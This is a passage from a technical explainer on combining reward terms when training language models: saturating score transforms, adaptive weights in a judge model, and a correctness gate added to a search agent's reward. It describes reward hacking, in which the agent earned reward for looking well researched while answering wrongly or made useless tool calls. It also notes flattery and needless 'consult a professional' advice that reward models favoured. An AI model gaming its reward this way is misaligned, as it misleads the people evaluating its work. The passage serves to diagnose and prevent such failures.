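A designer who wants medium answers can define a length term that is highest at medium length, as L1 does with its target lengths. The designer can also transform a score before adding it to the reward. For example, taking the square root of the brevity score raises it from 0.5 to 0.71 for medium answers and leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged. Medium answers with a quality of 0.70 then get the highest total reward at any brevity weight between about 0.28 and 0.34.

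### Exchange rates that depend on the score

The square root works because it gives more reward for the first half of the brevity score than for the second. A saturating transform takes this further, so that improvements add less and less once a score is good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose one for learned reward models. They choose a reference response that is good enough, subtract its score from the score r of the response, and use

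u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Here, σ(r − r_ref) is the predicted probability that people prefer the response to the reference. The value of a small increase in r is 1 minus this probability, so it is 0.5 for a response that scores the same as the reference, 0.1 for one preferred 90% of the time and 0.01 for one preferred 99% of the time.

When two transformed scores are added, how much gain in one quality offsets a loss in the other depends on the response. If a response beats the helpfulness reference 90% of the time and the harmlessness reference 50% of the time, a small gain in harmlessness offsets a loss in helpfulness five times as large. If it beats both references equally often, a small gain in one offsets an equal loss in the other.

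Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats each of two references 90% of the time with one that beats the first 45% of the time and the second 99% of the time. With β = 1, training on the sum of the raw scores favours neither response, because the sums are equal. Training on the sum of the transformed scores favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. The transformed scores are logarithms of the probabilities of beating each reference, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying those probabilities. The method therefore resembles the product of helpfulness and safety that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

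The transform also reduces the incentive to exploit small errors in a reward model. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish a response with a 99% chance of beating the reference from one with a 99.9% chance. That increase multiplies a response's relative likelihood by about 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one.

In their experiments, a small PaLM 2 model trained on the transformed sum did better than one trained on a weighted sum of raw scores, even after they tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the weighted sum. The main measure counted a response as a win only if it was above the starting model's median on both scores. The transform is designed to produce something close to this, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Their experiments on each score separately offer more independent evidence. In those experiments, the transform reduced list formatting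 and advice to consult a professional, two habits that the raw scores had encouraged.

The designer still has to choose the trade, but now does so through the reference values rather than the weights. A lower helpfulness reference makes the helpfulness reward saturate sooner, which shifts training pressure to harmlessness. For training on both scores, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses and the harmlessness reference at the median. The transform did worse than the raw score when it used one fixed reference for every prompt.

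### Shifting weight to lagging terms

The weights can also be changed during the run. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14B model to judge which of two responses is better by writing out a discussion between several evaluators. The four reward terms scored the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and the format. The format score was almost perfect after about 50 steps, while the other scores were still improving.

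Every five steps, their method compares the average score on each term with a target. If the score is below the target, the term's weight grows by a fraction of its current value equal to 0.35 times the gap. If the score is above the target, the weight shrinks by a fraction equal to 0.07 times the gap. The verdict weight started at 5 and could range from 3 to 10. The format weight started at 2 and could range from 1 to 4.

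The rule mostly raises weights. If the verdict score stayed 0.2 below its target, the verdict weight would grow by 7% per update and reach the limit of 10 after 11 updates, or 55 steps. A perfect format score exceeds its target of 0.99 by only 0.01, so the format weight would fall by less than 0.1% per update. If a target is out of reach, the weight rises to its upper limit and stays there, so the limits can matter more than the targets.

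Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was 89.53% on RewardBench and 83.77% on RM-Bench, two benchmarks for judges. The table shows how replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones changed its accuracy after training:

| Benchmark | With GRPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.45% → 89.98% | 89.74% → 91.33% |
| RM-Bench | 83.98% → 85.64% | 84.98% → 87.54% |

Adaptive weights improved results by 1.6 to 2.6 points across the two algorithms. Qian and colleagues attribute this to moving weight away from saturated terms. But once a term stops varying, it drops out of GDPO's update, so its weight hardly matters. The gain may instead come from giving the verdict more weight relative to the occasional formatting mistake. A run with fixed weights near the adaptive run's final values would show whether the weights had to change during training.

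An adaptive rule also changes the exchange rates between terms, and the designer may not accept the new ones. If a term lags because it conflicts with a more important one, raising its weight trains the policy to score lower on the more important term. The designer should therefore base the upper limits on the weights on the stated trade.

### Repairing the search agent's reward

The search agent in *What Broke & Why* needed a change in the form of its reward, because the plain sum rewarded good behaviour even in wrong answers. Verma replaced the sum with

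reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behaviour terms)

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The behaviour terms are the grounding reward minus the three penalties. They are multiplied by a factor that is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore gets no reward for looking well researched.

Verma prefers this smooth gate to a strict one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That isn't a strong reason, since the algorithms described here never differentiate the reward. Verma's better reason is that a nearly correct answer still gets some credit for good behaviour.

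The gate also switches off the penalties. A completely wrong answer scores 0 whether the model searched once or twenty times, so the reward does not discourage pointless searching in failed attempts. A designer could avoid this by gating only the rewards, though a policy that usually fails might then learn not to search.

Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped with the gate in place. A later run with the ungated sum performed worse but did not collapse, so other changes to the training probably also helped prevent the collapse. Another later run, rewarded only for F1, did collapse, with many useless tool calls, and Verma stopped it at around step 600, so the behaviour terms seem to have been worth keeping.

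The worst of these runs used a constant gate. If this gate multiplied the behaviour terms by the same number for every answer, the reward was still a weighted sum, but with different weights. The run's failure would then support Verma's view that new weights alone could not fix the problem. The original runs had not tested that view.

How much accuracy the gate added is unclear, because two evaluations of the same final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not explained the difference. Verma also warns that gating fails when almost every answer is wrong, because the behaviour terms then almost never add to the reward. On such tasks, the policy first needs partial credit, easier problems or fine-tuning on examples.

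### Signs of a wrong trade

The total reward can rise while one term falls, and the designer may have intended this. With a penalty of 0.00004 per token, losing 3 points of accuracy (0.03) to save 1,000 tokens (0.04) raises the total by 0.01. If the designer dislikes that result, they stated the wrong trade and need to change the weights. If the total falls while a minor term rises, normalisation is a more likely cause than the weights, since it can reward features that lower the composite reward. The designer should also track a measure of quality that is not in the reward, because every term can rise while the answers get worse.

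A change in weight may have no visible effect for several reasons. There may be no feature whose break-even point lies between the old weight and the new one, as seems to have happened when Liu and colleagues halved their length weight. The term may have stopped varying, or it may be the only one that varies in most groups, in which case GRPO cancels its weight. If the trade-off curve bends inward, the policy can also stay at one extreme until the weight crosses a threshold. Logging how much each term varies within groups would show whether the term has stopped varying or is the only one that varies. Trying a weight ten times larger or smaller can help distinguish the other two causes.

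A feature may also become more common on some prompts while its overall frequency stays the same. Suppose it starts in 10% of responses on every type of prompt, then rises to 30% on a fifth of the prompts and falls to 5% on the rest. The average is still 10%. This could happen with a shortcut that increases the reward only on problems the policy can't solve, or with flattery that a reward model prefers only in conversations about relationships. The designer should split the feature's frequency by difficulty, topic and system prompt. Where the feature has become more common, the designer can find the reward term responsible by comparing the scores each term gives to responses with and without it, as OpenAI did for its goblins.
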